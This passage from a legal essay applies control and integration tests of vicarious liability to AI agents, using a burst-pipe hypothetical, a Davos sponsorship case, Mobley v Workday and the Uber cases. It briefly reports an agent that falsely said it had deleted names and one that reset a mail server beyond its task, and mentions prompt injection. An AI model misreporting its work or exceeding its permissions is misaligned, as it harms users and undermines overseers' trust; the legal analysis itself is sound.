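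Some of these factors apply easily to an AI agent. A right to switch the agent off for any reason corresponds to a right of dismissal, and whoever gives the agent its passwords and connections has supplied the tools. Payment is little help, since nobody pays the agent, and nor is the parties' belief about their relationship, since one of them is software. Specialist skill suggests that a human worker is independent, because the worker brought it to the job, but it can mislead when applied to an AI agent, whose skill comes from its developer. A court that treated the agent as an independent business because of its skill would be crediting it with something one of the defendants had supplied.

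*Borello* also needs care because it concerned insurance for workers injured on the job, which the court distinguished from deciding whether an employer should pay a stranger injured by a worker. The list is good authority on which facts to collect, but weaker on how to weigh them in a tort claim.

### What to record for each point of control

In *Mersey Docks* (1947), an English case about a crane hired together with its driver, the judges focused on the driver's careless act and asked whose responsibility it was to prevent it, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Christian Brothers*. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as a test of whether two defendants can both be vicariously liable, but it is still a sensible way to start sorting the evidence. When a system has seven points of control, there is no useful answer to who controlled the agent, but it is usually possible to identify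 who could have kept it from turning off frost protection.

For each point of control, then, someone investigating the accident should record four things:

1. **Who held it.** The contracts and the account settings should both show this. If they disagree, the settings are usually the better guide to what a party could do, and the contract to what it was entitled to do. A right that nobody used still goes in the record.
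2. **Whether it bore on the harmful act.** A developer's training affects everything an agent does, but that is too general to be useful. The question is whether a different choice at this point would probably have prevented this act.
3. **Whether the holder could have used it in time.** "In time" includes the weeks before the accident, when a deployer could have changed a setting. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale, and if he is right, the controls that a party sets in advance will often matter more than any chance to intervene.
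4. **What document or log proves it.** An entry with no proof should stay in the record with a note that the proof is missing, since the reason it is missing may matter.

The fourth is likely to cause the most trouble. Yao wants whichever company controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. If that company kept no records, or kept only those that helped it, Yao would let a court assume the missing records would have hurt its case, or shift the burden of proof to it. Without such a rule, companies could improve their chances in court by recording less.

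According to Cheong and colleagues, companies design their current software logs for debugging, so the logs often don't show which party shaped a particular step. Cheong and colleagues propose logs that could trace, for instance, a developer's rule overriding a user's instruction. The agent's own account can be wrong. They also describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when the names were still in the session it was working from. A record of the command that reached the heating controller is therefore better evidence than the agent's later explanation of its reasons.

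### The burst pipe, point by point

Suppose the heating agent turned off frost protection at 10 p.m. and the pipe burst at 5 a.m. The manager's settings let the agent change frost protection without anyone's approval, and the tenant saw only a message that the agent had "optimised" the heating.

| Point of control | Who held it | Did it bear on turning off frost protection? | Could the holder have used it in time? | Proof |
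|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Weakly, through the agent's general tendency to weigh savings against damage | Before release, but without knowledge of this building | Test results and model documentation |
| Baseline rules and safety filters | Developer | Perhaps, if a general rule against disabling protective equipment was practicable | Before release or in an update | Versions of the rules, filter logs |
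| System prompt | Manager | Yes. One sentence could have told the agent to leave frost protection on | On any day before the accident | Dated versions of the prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Manager | Yes, directly. Without permission to change that setting, the agent could not have done it | On any day before the accident | Permission settings and the history of changes to them |
| Monitoring and approvals | Manager | Yes. An approval step would have put the decision to a person | Before the act, or in the seven hours after it if an alert had gone out | Approval rules, alert settings, log of the command |
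| Task instruction | Tenant | Only by setting the goal | The tenant could have added a limit, but had no reason to know that one was needed | The tenant's message and what the screen showed |
| Off switch | Tenant for the task, manager for the agent, developer for the model | Hardly. Stopping the agent would not have turned frost protection back on | Only before ten o'clock, when nobody knew of a problem | Account and access records |

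The permissions row matters most because it is closest to the Restatement's "manner and means". The manager decided what the agent could change, and therefore which methods of saving money it could use. The developer and the manager each have control at three or more points, but comparing those counts would be misleading because most of the developer's control is remote from the act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates "access control", which covers the data a system can read, from "action control", which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The manager's mistake was in action control. An agent that could only read the boiler's settings could have told the tenant where the money was going. The manager made a separate choice to let the agent change every setting in the building,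 which the tenant's request did not require. Cheong and colleagues report a similar mismatch with a real agent, which reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

On these facts, the manager looks most like the agent's employer under the American test. An English court that accepted the analogy would probably also treat the manager as the party in control, since the manager decided what the agent was for and could change or withdraw the agent. The tenant could direct the agent only within limits the manager had set, and on the manager's equipment.

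Different facts would change the result. If the developer sold a finished heating agent with a fixed list of tools, and the manager could not remove frost protection from that list, the developer would control the agent's permissions. The manager would still decide whether to connect the agent at all. If the tenant had written "turn off everything you can reach, including frost protection", the tenant would have chosen the means as well as the goal. The manager's permissions would still have made the act possible, so both the tenant and the manager would have had control over it.

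### A user who sets only the goal

Yao reaches a similar result for users by a more general argument. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a speaking slot chooses the goal but not whom the agent contacts, what it offers them or what terms it accepts. In American law, that user resembles an independent contractor's customer, who is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao concludes that liability for harmful methods should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without limiting them, rather than automatically on the user.

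Yao's main example is the Davos case, in which the agent negotiated overnight with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means to the user's goal, but one the user never saw or approved. A general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. If the product let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to sign contracts or make payments would share the fault.

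The part about the user is persuasive for someone like the tenant but less so for the owner of a personal assistant, because the argument relies on what the user did, while the control test depends on what the user had a right to do. A roofer can refuse to let a customer choose his nails, but an AI agent will usually try to follow a user's instruction about means, and nothing prevented the man from adding "do not agree to pay anything". While he was asleep, his position was much like that of the farm owner who lived abroad. Yao could reply that a right to direct the means is of little use to a user who cannot see what they are, whereas the farm owner could have telephoned and asked what was going on. This is presumably why Yao puts so much weight on whether the interface gave the man a real chance to check the commitment first.

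Even if the control test shows that the user is not liable, it does not follow that the developer or deployer is. Customers are not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness because the contractor is liable instead. If the AI agent is treated as the contractor, it has no money or legal personality, so it cannot take on that liability. The control test does not then assign the loss to anyone else, and the victim could equally be left to bear it.

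To fill the gap, Yao compares the developer to a firm that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools and failed to limit their use. Such a firm is directly liable, either for its own carelessness or for defects in the tools, and the usual burden of proof applies. Yao's own summary of the Davos case lists design defect alongside the control test. If a developer had included sensible spending limits and the agent got round them, the developer might not be liable, whereas an employer in the same position would still have to pay for an employee's carelessness.

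The argument works better if the contractor is the business that supplies the agent, and the agent is that business's worker. When a roofer is careless, the roofing firm is liable rather than the householder. A court would then have to apply the control test again, to the developer and the deployer separately, to decide which of them is in the roofing firm's position. The table gives a fairly clear answer for the burst pipe. In the Davos case, the answer depends on who set the agent's permissions to send messages and make commitments. If the man had installed the agent himself and connected it to his own accounts, he was the deployer as well as the user, and the argument would make him liable.

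The Davos case is also hard to apply to injured strangers because the man himself lost the money. A court deciding whether he owed the 24,000 francs would normally ask about authority, not vicarious liability. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. A human assistant who had been asked for meetings could hardly have believed that the man wanted a sponsorship on this scale. The case is therefore good evidence that a goal does not imply every means of reaching it, but weaker evidence about who should compensate an outsider when one of those means causes damage.

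In England the comparison with a contractor's customer is somewhat weaker, because the modern test requires only that an employer control what the worker does, not how. A user who sets an agent's goal has that much control. The tenant would probably still avoid liability, but because of some other feature of the relationship, such as the tenant having no business of which the agent could be a part.

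### When control is spread among many parties

Cheong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the table can ever produce a clear answer. American agency law is built around one principal directing one agent, but different parties may control the weights, prompts, filters and tools that shape an AI agent's behaviour. They argue that none of the companies involved fits the legal role of Agent, and that it is often impossible to say who the Principal is. The developer not only gives the agent orders from outside but also shapes its reasoning through training. Outsiders can also influence the agent through "prompt injection", by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Cheong and colleagues conclude that respondeat superior does not fit AI agents.

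A defendant could turn this into a simple defence: everybody had some control, so nobody had enough.

The defence would require more control than the cases do. The football company could not stop a referee from giving a bad penalty, and the Supreme Court said that an employer does not need a right to intervene in every part of the work. The cucumber grower did not supervise the harvest at all. Courts look for enough control of the relevant kind, and one party can have that even when others also have some control.

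Agency relationships can also involve more than two people. The Restatement allows several "coprincipals" to appoint one agent for the same matter. It also allows an agent with the authority to do so to appoint a subagent, who is then an agent of both the appointing agent and the original principal. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency often involves intermediaries, but say that the law breaks such arrangements into pairs. That is correct, and a court could do the same with an AI agent, examining its relationship with the developer, then the manager, then the tenant, without first deciding which of them was the true principal.

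Their worry about divided loyalty matters more in disputes between a user and the company behind the agent. A user has good reason to care whether an agent that books hotels secretly favours the developer's commercial partners. The shopkeeper needs to know who could have kept the heating agent away from the frost protection, not whose interests it was serving. He may well be able to learn that from the logs, even if nobody can explain how the model reached its decision.

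This reply does not cover every case. Suppose the developer updates the model so that it follows cost-saving instructions more aggressively, and the manager's prompt, which worked well with the old version, now leads to frozen pipes. The developer could have tested for the change but did not know about the prompt, while the manager knew the prompt but may not have known about the update. Each controlled half of the cause. The table would record that accurately, but it would not show that either had enough control. The reply also does not cover an agent that follows an instruction a stranger hid in a tenant's email. The stranger would have the most direct influence on the act, but no court would call the stranger an employer.

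Cheong and colleagues' suggestions for such cases include strict liability for certain kinds of harm and presumptions against the party that holds the evidence. They accept the basic idea behind respondeat superior, that liability belongs with whoever is best placed to manage the risk, but object to its detailed tests. The control test can still identify who was best placed to manage the risk in a straightforward permissions failure like the burst pipe. The case for replacing the test is stronger where two companies' choices interact.

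### Giving control up

If control brings liability, a business has a reason to reduce its control. The building manager might stop reading the agent's logs, remove the approval step and leave every setting as the developer supplied it. If a pipe then burst, the manager could say that the agent had been running itself. A rule that rewarded the manager for this would be bad, because oversight prevents accidents.

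Part of the answer is that the test depends on the right to control. The manager still has the administrator's password, so it can change the prompt or disconnect the boiler from the agent at any time. Choosing not to is like the absent farm owner choosing not to visit. Once a court counts this unused right, whether the manager supervises the agent does not change its exposure to liability. A manager that will be liable either way does better to watch the agent, because it will have fewer burst pipes.

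The nearest authority is *Borello*, a case about cucumber pickers. The grower kept no supervisor in the field. Fourteen families set their own hours, decided when to pick each cucumber and received half of the gross proceeds. A printed agreement described them as self-employed and left the method of harvesting "solely" to them. A majority of the California Supreme Court still held that they were employees. The grower owned the land, chose and planted the crop, supplied the bins and took the harvest to the buyer, so it had kept all the control it needed. In the majority's view, the families worked without supervision because the job was simple, not because they were running their own businesses. A company could not avoid its statutory duties by splitting production into small steps and denying control over one of them, and the label in the agreement did not decide whether the families were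 employees.

Justice Kaufman, writing for the two dissenting judges, thought the grower really had given up its rights. Its witnesses had testified that it could not dismiss a family during the harvest, even for bad work, and had no say over when they picked. The families also earned nothing if the crop failed. As the disagreement shows, a right that a business chooses not to use can look much like one it no longer has. The difference may be easier to prove in a case about an AI agent, because account settings show whether the manager could have changed the permissions that night. The judges in *Borello* had to rely on a short hearing at which none of the families testified.

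A user can also reduce supervision on purpose, since many agents have an autonomous mode in which they stop asking for approval. Yao treats the decision to turn it on as a "user-authorized relaxation of control" that should be logged like any other instruction. If the user understood the risk, the decision may increase the user's share of the fault. It does not excuse a developer whose product treats "send replies autonomously" as permission to publish false accusations. Turning on autonomous mode is itself a use of control, and a user who can turn it off again has given up little of that control.

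Sometimes a business gives up its right to control an agent. A manager that buys a product only the developer can configure cannot change the agent's permissions. There is nothing improper about that if the developer takes over the control and has the money to pay for what goes wrong. The manager would still keep some control that it cannot transfer, since it chose to connect the product to the boilers and can disconnect it.

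The harder case is when the right to control the agent disappears without passing to anyone else. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot later withdraw the copies or switch them off. It controlled only the training. If a hobbyist with no savings then runs the model as an agent and it damages a stranger's property, the control test points to the hobbyist. The distinction between having a right and using it does not help the stranger, because the developer no longer has the right.

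## Applying the integration test: whose business the agent was part of

Long before AI, courts had trouble with workers whose employers could not direct how they worked. A hospital manager cannot tell a surgeon where to cut. If liability depended on control over method, a hospital would be liable for its porters but not its surgeons, and employers would become less liable as their staff became more skilled. In the early twentieth century, English hospitals made roughly the argument that they were not liable for staff whose methods they could not control, with some success. The Court of Appeal rejected it in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), where a patient was treated for two stiff fingers and left hospital with four stiff fingers. The hospital was liable, although its managers could not have told the doctors how to treat his hand.

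Lord Justice Denning, one of the judges in *Cassidy*, proposed a different test the next year in *Stevenson Jordan and Harrison v Macdonald and Evans* (1952), a copyright case. A management engineer had written a book, partly from public lectures and partly from an assignment for one of his employer's clients, and the employer claimed the rights. Denning said that an employee does his work "as an integral part of the business", while a contractor's work, although done for the business, is "not integrated into it but is only accessory to it". The employer got the rights only to the part that came from the client's assignment.

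Denning's examples are more useful than his definition. He classed a chauffeur and a newspaper's staff reporter as employees, and a taxi driver and an outside contributor to a newspaper as contractors. The chauffeur and the taxi driver may have the same skill and drive the same passenger along the same road, but only the chauffeur is part of the passenger's establishment.

### Work that is "akin to employment"

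Integration became central to vicarious liability in the UK Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants*, known as *Christian Brothers*. The claimants were 170 men who alleged that they were abused between 1958 and 1992 at St William's, a residential school for boys, mostly by brothers in a teaching order. The order had never owned the school. Outside managers employed the brothers under ordinary contracts and accepted vicarious liability, but they wanted the order to share the cost. The Court of Appeal had focused on how far the order controlled the brothers and found too little control to make it liable.

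The Supreme Court disagreed. The order had a hierarchy like a company's, and the brothers taught because a superior had sent them to teach. Teaching was the order's mission, and its rules governed how the brothers treated pupils, and even banned them from touching a child's face. Unlike ordinary employees, the brothers had no contract with the order and received no wages from it, and they transferred their salaries to a trust. Lord Phillips thought neither difference mattered, since the brothers' vows tied them to the order more closely than a contract would have done. The court held that the relationship was close enough to employment to make the order liable.

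UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* traces the reasoning to two earlier decisions. In one, the Court of Appeal said that control was important but not decisive. In the other, the test was whether a worker was "so much a part of the work, business or organisation" that it was just to make the employer answer for him. This is close to Denning's test, but it adds justice as a consideration.

An AI agent has no employment contract and is not paid. After *Christian Brothers*, neither fact alone should defeat a vicarious liability claim, provided that a court could first overcome the objection that software cannot commit a tort.

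### A business of one's own

The test needs a limit, because businesses depend on many people who do not work for them in the relevant sense. The UK Supreme Court set one in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays required job applicants to pass a medical examination and sent many of them to Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor. The claimants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them during examinations between 1968 and about 1984. The bank arranged the appointments and, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), gave him a report form with the bank's name at the top. Two lower courts had held Barclays vicariously liable.

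The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. Lady Hale said the question remained whether the wrongdoer was "carrying on business on his own account" or was in a relationship akin to employment. According to a summary by Deka Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for the bank, she reasoned that Dr Bates had no retainer, could refuse an examination, and presumably carried his own insurance. He worked for Barclays, which chose the questions it wanted him to answer, but she considered that much the same would be true of its window cleaners or auditors.

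Australia limits vicarious liability more strictly. In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), an assistant priest had abused a child while carrying out pastoral duties for his diocese. Everyone accepted that he was not an employee, and the High Court of Australia held by six to one that vicarious liability should not extend to relationships akin to employment (Foster, 2024, *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*). Crown Law's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41* reports that the judges left any extension to the legislature. Oxford Faculty of Law blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) calls this a striking departure from the law in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore.

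Australian courts will not extend vicarious liability to a priest, even though he is a human being who can commit a tort and his life is bound up with his diocese, so they are very unlikely to extend it to a heating controller. Anyone who wants a business in Australia to answer for an AI agent as an employer would therefore have to persuade a parliament to change the law. In England, a claimant can still argue that an AI agent is like an employee, but would have to show that it is more like the brothers than like Dr Bates.

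### Questions to ask about an AI agent

Five questions bring out the relevant facts.

1. **Does the agent do work that the business would otherwise pay its own staff to do?** A yes is helpful but not enough, since companies also need auditors.
2. **Does it act under the business's name?** The form in *Barclays* shows that a name alone carries little weight on this test. A business that leads outsiders to rely on its name may be liable on the separate ground of apparent agency.
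3. **Is it built into the business's systems and data?** An agent with standing access to a company's records, and months of stored information about how the company works, resembles a member of staff. An agent that receives one file and returns one answer is closer to Dr Bates.
4. **Who earns from each task?** The agent keeps nothing, so the useful facts are who receives more money when it does one more job and who loses money when it does the job badly.
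5. **Does the supplier serve many customers on equal terms?** If so, the supplier is probably in business on its own account, as Dr Bates was.

The supplier was never likely to be the customer's employee, and the answer to the fifth question confirms only that it is not. The agent could still be working in either party's business. A roofing firm may sell finished roofs to a hundred customers, and its roofers are still its own workers. But when a toolmaker sells hammers to as many customers, the people using them work for those customers. A court would need to know which of these the developer resembles. A developer that takes on the whole job and charges for the result is like the roofing firm. It is closer to the toolmaker if it charges for access to a model and leaves its customers to turn the model into a worker.

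### The heating agent and the apple tree

The heating agent had a business between its developer and its user, but many agents do not. Suppose a woman subscribes to a personal agent that its developer sells directly to the public. She asks it to have a dead tree removed from her garden. The agent books a tree surgeon but gives him the house number next door, and he cuts down the neighbour's healthy apple tree. The neighbour has never used the agent. A human assistant who sent the wrong address would have been careless.

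| Question | Heating agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work the business would otherwise staff? | Yes. The manager would need a caretaker | Hardly. Most people would have made the call themselves |
| Whose name? | The manager's, as far as the tenants can see | The developer's brand, although it makes bookings for the user |
| Whose systems and data? | The manager's boilers, settings and tenant accounts | The developer's servers, with access to the user's email and calendar |
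| Who earns from each task? | The manager, which saves wages and fuel. The developer is paid for access | The developer, through subscriptions and perhaps commission. The user earns nothing |
| Same terms for many customers? | Yes for the model, but the manager adapted it to this building | Yes, for the whole product |

The heating agent is part of the manager's business, because the manager looks after the building for a living and gave the agent a job that a caretaker would otherwise do. The developer resembles a toolmaker, or at most an agency that trains caretakers and sends them out. The tenant has no business that the agent could be part of and is only one of the people the service is for.

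In the apple tree case, no business has taken the agent on as staff. The only business it is plainly part of is the developer's, which does errands for subscribers. On these facts, the developer looks like the roofing firm and the user like the householder who called it.

The result is less certain for the personal agent than for the heating agent, because an employer does not have to be a business. The owner of a private car can employ a chauffeur and be liable for his driving. The developer would argue that its agent is like a chauffeur, since it has the user's passwords, remembers her preferences and works for her every day. The user would answer that it is more like a taxi, since the developer serves millions of people on the same terms and she has no more say in how the service is run than a taxi passenger does. The user's argument seems stronger for an agent that she opens when she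 needs an errand done. It weakens as the agent takes over more of her affairs, and weakens further if she uses it at work. If she were a florist and the agent took her orders and arranged her deliveries, it would be doing a shop assistant's job in her business.

### A software company that did part of the hiring

The best-known American case on AI and delegated work is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court, N.D. California, 2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, but didn't sue the employers that used its recruitment software. He alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs at those companies and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

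The federal statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally carry out, such as rejecting applicants. Workday said it was only a software vendor, but Mobley alleged that its software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' own criteria by rote. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet program to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, where the company that makes the program has not taken over any of the hiring.

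Lin was also worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing, she described a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing this. Because the employers would not have intended to discriminate, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the vendor could not be sued as their agent.

Her reasoning resembles the first of the five questions, since it depends on whose work the software was doing, but it leads to a different kind of liability. *Mobley* concerns statutory agency, and the statutes make the vendor directly liable for its own part in the hiring. Nobody in the case is vicariously liable for software. The "agent" is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, so the objection about the missing wrongdoer doesn't arise. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California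 Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin took the same view of California's statute in June 2026, when she rejected Workday's argument that its liability had to depend on that of its customers.

Mobley had not alleged that the employers kept Workday's tools under tight control. In the 2024 decision, Lin counted this in favour of allowing the claim, because it meant that suing Workday would not merely duplicate a claim against its customers. Yet at common law an agent acts subject to a principal's control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, tries to reconcile Lin's reasoning with this rule. Employers cannot inspect the scoring rules, but they can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang argues that these retained rights are enough control to make the vendor an agent, even though the employer has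 given up the screening itself.

That is a plausible reading of "agent" in a statute that courts read broadly. It would be too broad a test for vicarious liability, because a company can also end its window cleaner's contract and reject bad work. Chang treats the two issues separately and says that Mobley does not need to show that Workday was its customers' employee.

Chang would use "decisional weight" to determine whether a vendor is an employer's agent. A vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scores has none. A vendor that only makes recommendations is an agent if recruiters rubber-stamp them, but not if recruiters weigh them alongside other considerations. This distinction would be useful outside employment law, because it separates developers whose AI agents decide from those whose AI agents advise. In the burst-pipe case the AI agent plainly decided, but the manager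 had set it up to do so, and no statute makes the developer answerable to the shopkeeper as the manager's "agent".

The case began in February 2023 but is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring the case as a class action. In its reply of 10 November, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it "made none of the decisions they challenge", that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that whether it acted as anyone's agent can only be decided job by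 job. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact an agent.

### Objections to the test

Judges have complained that the integration test is vague. In *Ready Mixed Concrete* (1968), a case about a lorry driver, Mr Justice MacKenna said Denning's approach raised "more questions than I know how to answer", starting with what it means to be part of an organisation. Denning's examples are easy because people already know how to classify a chauffeur, but they have no similar instinct about a heating agent. Two sensible judges could weigh the five answers differently.

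The test can also be circular. Deans Court's *Nick Fewtrell Successful in the Supreme Court for Barclays* quotes Lady Hale's distinction between work done for an employer as part of that employer's business and work done by an independent contractor as part of the contractor's business. This distinction is of little help when it is not yet known whether the worker is a contractor. Relying on facts that can be established without either label, such as the missing retainer and the other clients in *Barclays*, avoids the problem. The five questions are meant to identify such facts, and they are only as good as the evidence for each answer.

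A third objection, which matters more for AI agents, is that the integration test will usually point to the deployer, whoever caused the fault, because the deployer brings the agent into a business. If a careless update by the developer had made the heating agent reckless, the agent would still be part of the manager's business. Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would instead trace how the choices of developers, deployers and users led to the harmful act, using the AI system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of human fault.

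This is partly an objection to vicarious liability itself. An employer has to pay for the harm a careless employee causes even if somebody else trained him badly, and the injured person does not have to find out why the employee was careless. After paying the shopkeeper, the manager can try to recover the money from the developer. That is reasonable when the manager has insurance and a decent contract, but it works poorly when the manager is a small firm that bought the product on standard terms from a very large company, because the shopkeeper may get a judgment that the manager cannot pay.

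The integration test relies mostly on evidence that is easy to obtain. Contracts, invoices and job descriptions will often show whose work the agent was doing, even if nobody kept a useful log. The test also fits the reason Lord Burrows gave in *BXB* for vicarious liability, which is that an organisation should bear the cost of wrongs by those it has integrated into its work. A deployer cannot avoid liability under the test by supervising the agent less, because the agent is still doing the deployer's work.

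A manager might try to avoid liability by paying a separate company to run the heating with that company's own AI agent, then arguing that the company was an independent contractor. If the company looks after other buildings and has its own insurance, the manager is probably right, and the shopkeeper can claim against the company. If the manager set the company up last month and is its only customer, the argument is weaker, because the company has little in common with Dr Bates, who had a portfolio of clients.

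### Where control and integration give different answers

The integration test and the control test both point to the manager in the burst-pipe case. They often agree, because a business that takes a worker into its operations normally gains the right to direct him. A stranger harmed by a hobbyist's downloaded model also gets no more help from the integration test than from the control test. The developer earns nothing from the tasks that copy performs, and Chang accepts that publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the publisher an agent of whoever deploys it.

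In the apple tree case, the user could have told the agent to check the address with her before booking. An American court might treat that as a right to control how the agent did its work, which would suggest she was its employer. She looks less like an employer if the court considers whose business the agent was part of.

They also diverge when a developer sells a finished heating agent with locked settings, because the developer then has most of the control but the agent is still doing the manager's caretaking. English and American courts might well decide this case differently. English courts treat control and integration as features of a single relationship, and the manager would still decide what the agent is for, so the manager would probably still be the more likely employer. An American court that followed the Restatement would start with who controlled the manner and means of the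 work, and under *Borello* the manager's regular business being caretaking would be just one factor among many. The manager would have a much better chance of persuading that court to treat the developer as the employer.

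## How courts found control in platform work

Uber writes the software its drivers use, drivers choose when they work, and passengers order each trip and rate it afterwards. Each controls part of the job, much as the developer, the deployer and the user each control part of what an AI agent does. Judges who looked closely at how the app works have usually rejected Uber's argument, made in several countries, that it controls too little of the job to be the drivers' employer.

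Those judges were deciding about employment rights. The drivers wanted rights such as a minimum wage and paid holidays from the company they worked for, whereas the shopkeeper with the ruined stock wants compensation for an accident. A court can grant the first claim and reject the second. In *Barclays*, the case about the self-employed doctor, Lady Hale declined to tie vicarious liability to the statutory definition of a "worker" because the two had developed for different reasons. A driver's right to holiday pay therefore does not make Uber liable for his driving, and injured passengers have had to bring their own cases.

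The findings of fact carry over better to injury claims. If a ratings system controls how drivers behave, it does so whoever is suing. The courts' suspicion of contractual labels also carries over, but for a different reason. English judges disregarded Uber's description of its drivers partly because Parliament had barred employers from contracting out of workers' rights. An injured stranger doesn't need such a rule, because he never agreed to the contract between Uber and the driver and its wording can hardly bind him.

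### Uber in London

The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). Two drivers, Mr Aslam and Mr Farrar, brought a test case when Uber had about 40,000 drivers in the United Kingdom. They claimed to be "workers", a statutory category that covers employees and self-employed people who personally do work for a party that is not simply a client or customer of their business.

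Uber's case was that it supplied technology and acted as a booking agent. On this account, each driver made a contract directly with each passenger, and the 20% of the fare that Uber kept was a fee for its services to the driver. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, and stressed five findings about how the work was done in practice:

1. Uber set the fare. A driver could charge less, but the discount came out of his own pocket.
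2. Uber wrote the terms on which drivers worked and the terms on which they carried passengers. The drivers had no say in either.
3. Uber restricted a driver's choice of trips once he had logged on. He did not learn the destination until he picked up the passenger. If he refused or cancelled too many trips, the app sent him warnings and then shut him out for ten minutes, which an internal Uber document called a "penalty".
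4. Uber controlled much of how he did the job. It vetted the cars, the app suggested the route, and passengers rated him from one to five after each trip. If his average stayed too low, Uber eventually dropped him.
5. Uber kept drivers and passengers apart. Neither learned the other's contact details, so a driver could not build up regular customers.

Uber's driver ratings are a way of managing staff, unlike most ratings online. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, compared Uber with websites that book hotel rooms. Hotels set their own prices and offer different rooms, and guests use the ratings to choose among them. An Uber passenger gets the nearest driver and cannot pay more for a better one, so only Uber acts on the ratings.

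An AI company might well repeat two of Uber's arguments. Uber said that it penalised drivers for refusing trips because refusals delayed passengers. Leggatt did not doubt this, but thought that a good commercial reason for a control did not make the driver any less subordinate. Uber also said that licensing rules required some of its controls, but he gave those controls just as much weight. On the same approach, a developer's safety filters would still count as its control even if a regulator had required them.

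The drivers' freedom to choose their hours did not defeat the claim either. The UK Supreme Court upheld a finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged on in their licensed area and willing to accept trips. Similarly, someone who occasionally picks fruit for a farmer is still working for the farmer while he picks. By the same reasoning, an AI model serving thousands of other customers can be under one business's control while it does that business's task.

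### Uber in New Zealand

In *Rasier Operations BV v E Tū Incorporated* (2025), the Supreme Court of New Zealand examined the tests in more detail. Two unions brought the case for four drivers, who had to show that they were employees because New Zealand's statute has no intermediate category of "worker". The statute requires a court to find the "real nature" of the relationship. *Bryson v Three Foot Six* (2005) had held that this inquiry includes control, integration and whether the worker is in business on his own account (known in New Zealand as the "fundamental test"). These tests come from the common law, as vicarious liability does, so the court's reasoning applies more easily to a claim by an injured third party than the English reasoning about a statutory "worker" does.

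On 17 November 2025 all five judges held that the drivers were employees while working for Uber, but they split three to two on the reasoning.

Under Uber's contract, drivers bought "lead generation services" and agreed that Uber did not direct or control them. The majority, Chief Justice Winkelmann and Justices Williams and Miller, compared this with what happens on a trip. The passenger asks Uber for a ride, Uber offers a fare, and the passenger accepts, all before any driver is involved. The app offers the trip to the nearest driver, who has about 15 seconds to accept it and usually knows only the passenger's first name, rating and distance away. Uber collects the fare, keeps 28%, and prepares an "invoice" from the driver that the passenger never receives. The majority thought no passenger getting into the car could reasonably be expected to believe they were making a contract with the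 driver. They agreed with the Court of Appeal that parts of Uber's paperwork were "window-dressing".

Uber's app logged a driver off if he let three offers in a row go by, though he was formally free to refuse any trip and could log straight back on. To see the direction and length of a trip beforehand, he had to accept at least 85% of offers, cancel no more than 3% of trips, keep an average rating of at least 4.70 and earn at least 1,000 points in three months. A trip earned one point, or five at busy times. Uber therefore gave drivers the information they needed to choose between trips only if they refused few of them.

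The two groups of judges used the tests as follows.

| Test | Winkelmann, Williams and Miller | Glazebrook and Ellen France |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A court infers it objectively from the contract and other evidence, and gives no weight to wording that disguises the relationship | What both sides actually intended counts. Uber and the drivers meant the drivers to be independent |
| Control | Very close while a driver is logged on | Very strong, and incentives are part of it |
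| Integration | No premises or uniforms, but the drivers are the face of a business that sells rides | Strong. Uber cannot sell rides without drivers, and the passengers are Uber's customers |
| Own business | Some signs of it, but drivers cannot set prices, influence how much work they get or build goodwill | Cars, hours and outside work are strong signs of it, but integration and dependence on Uber override them |

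Justices Glazebrook and Ellen France thought the Court of Appeal had given actual intention no role. One driver, Mr Ang, had answered an advertisement that promised at least $35 an hour and stressed being one's own boss. All four drivers had signed contracts stating that they were not employees, and the two judges saw no evidence that they had misunderstood this. They concluded that the drivers had meant to run their own businesses, which weighed against finding that they were employees but not enough to prevent that finding.

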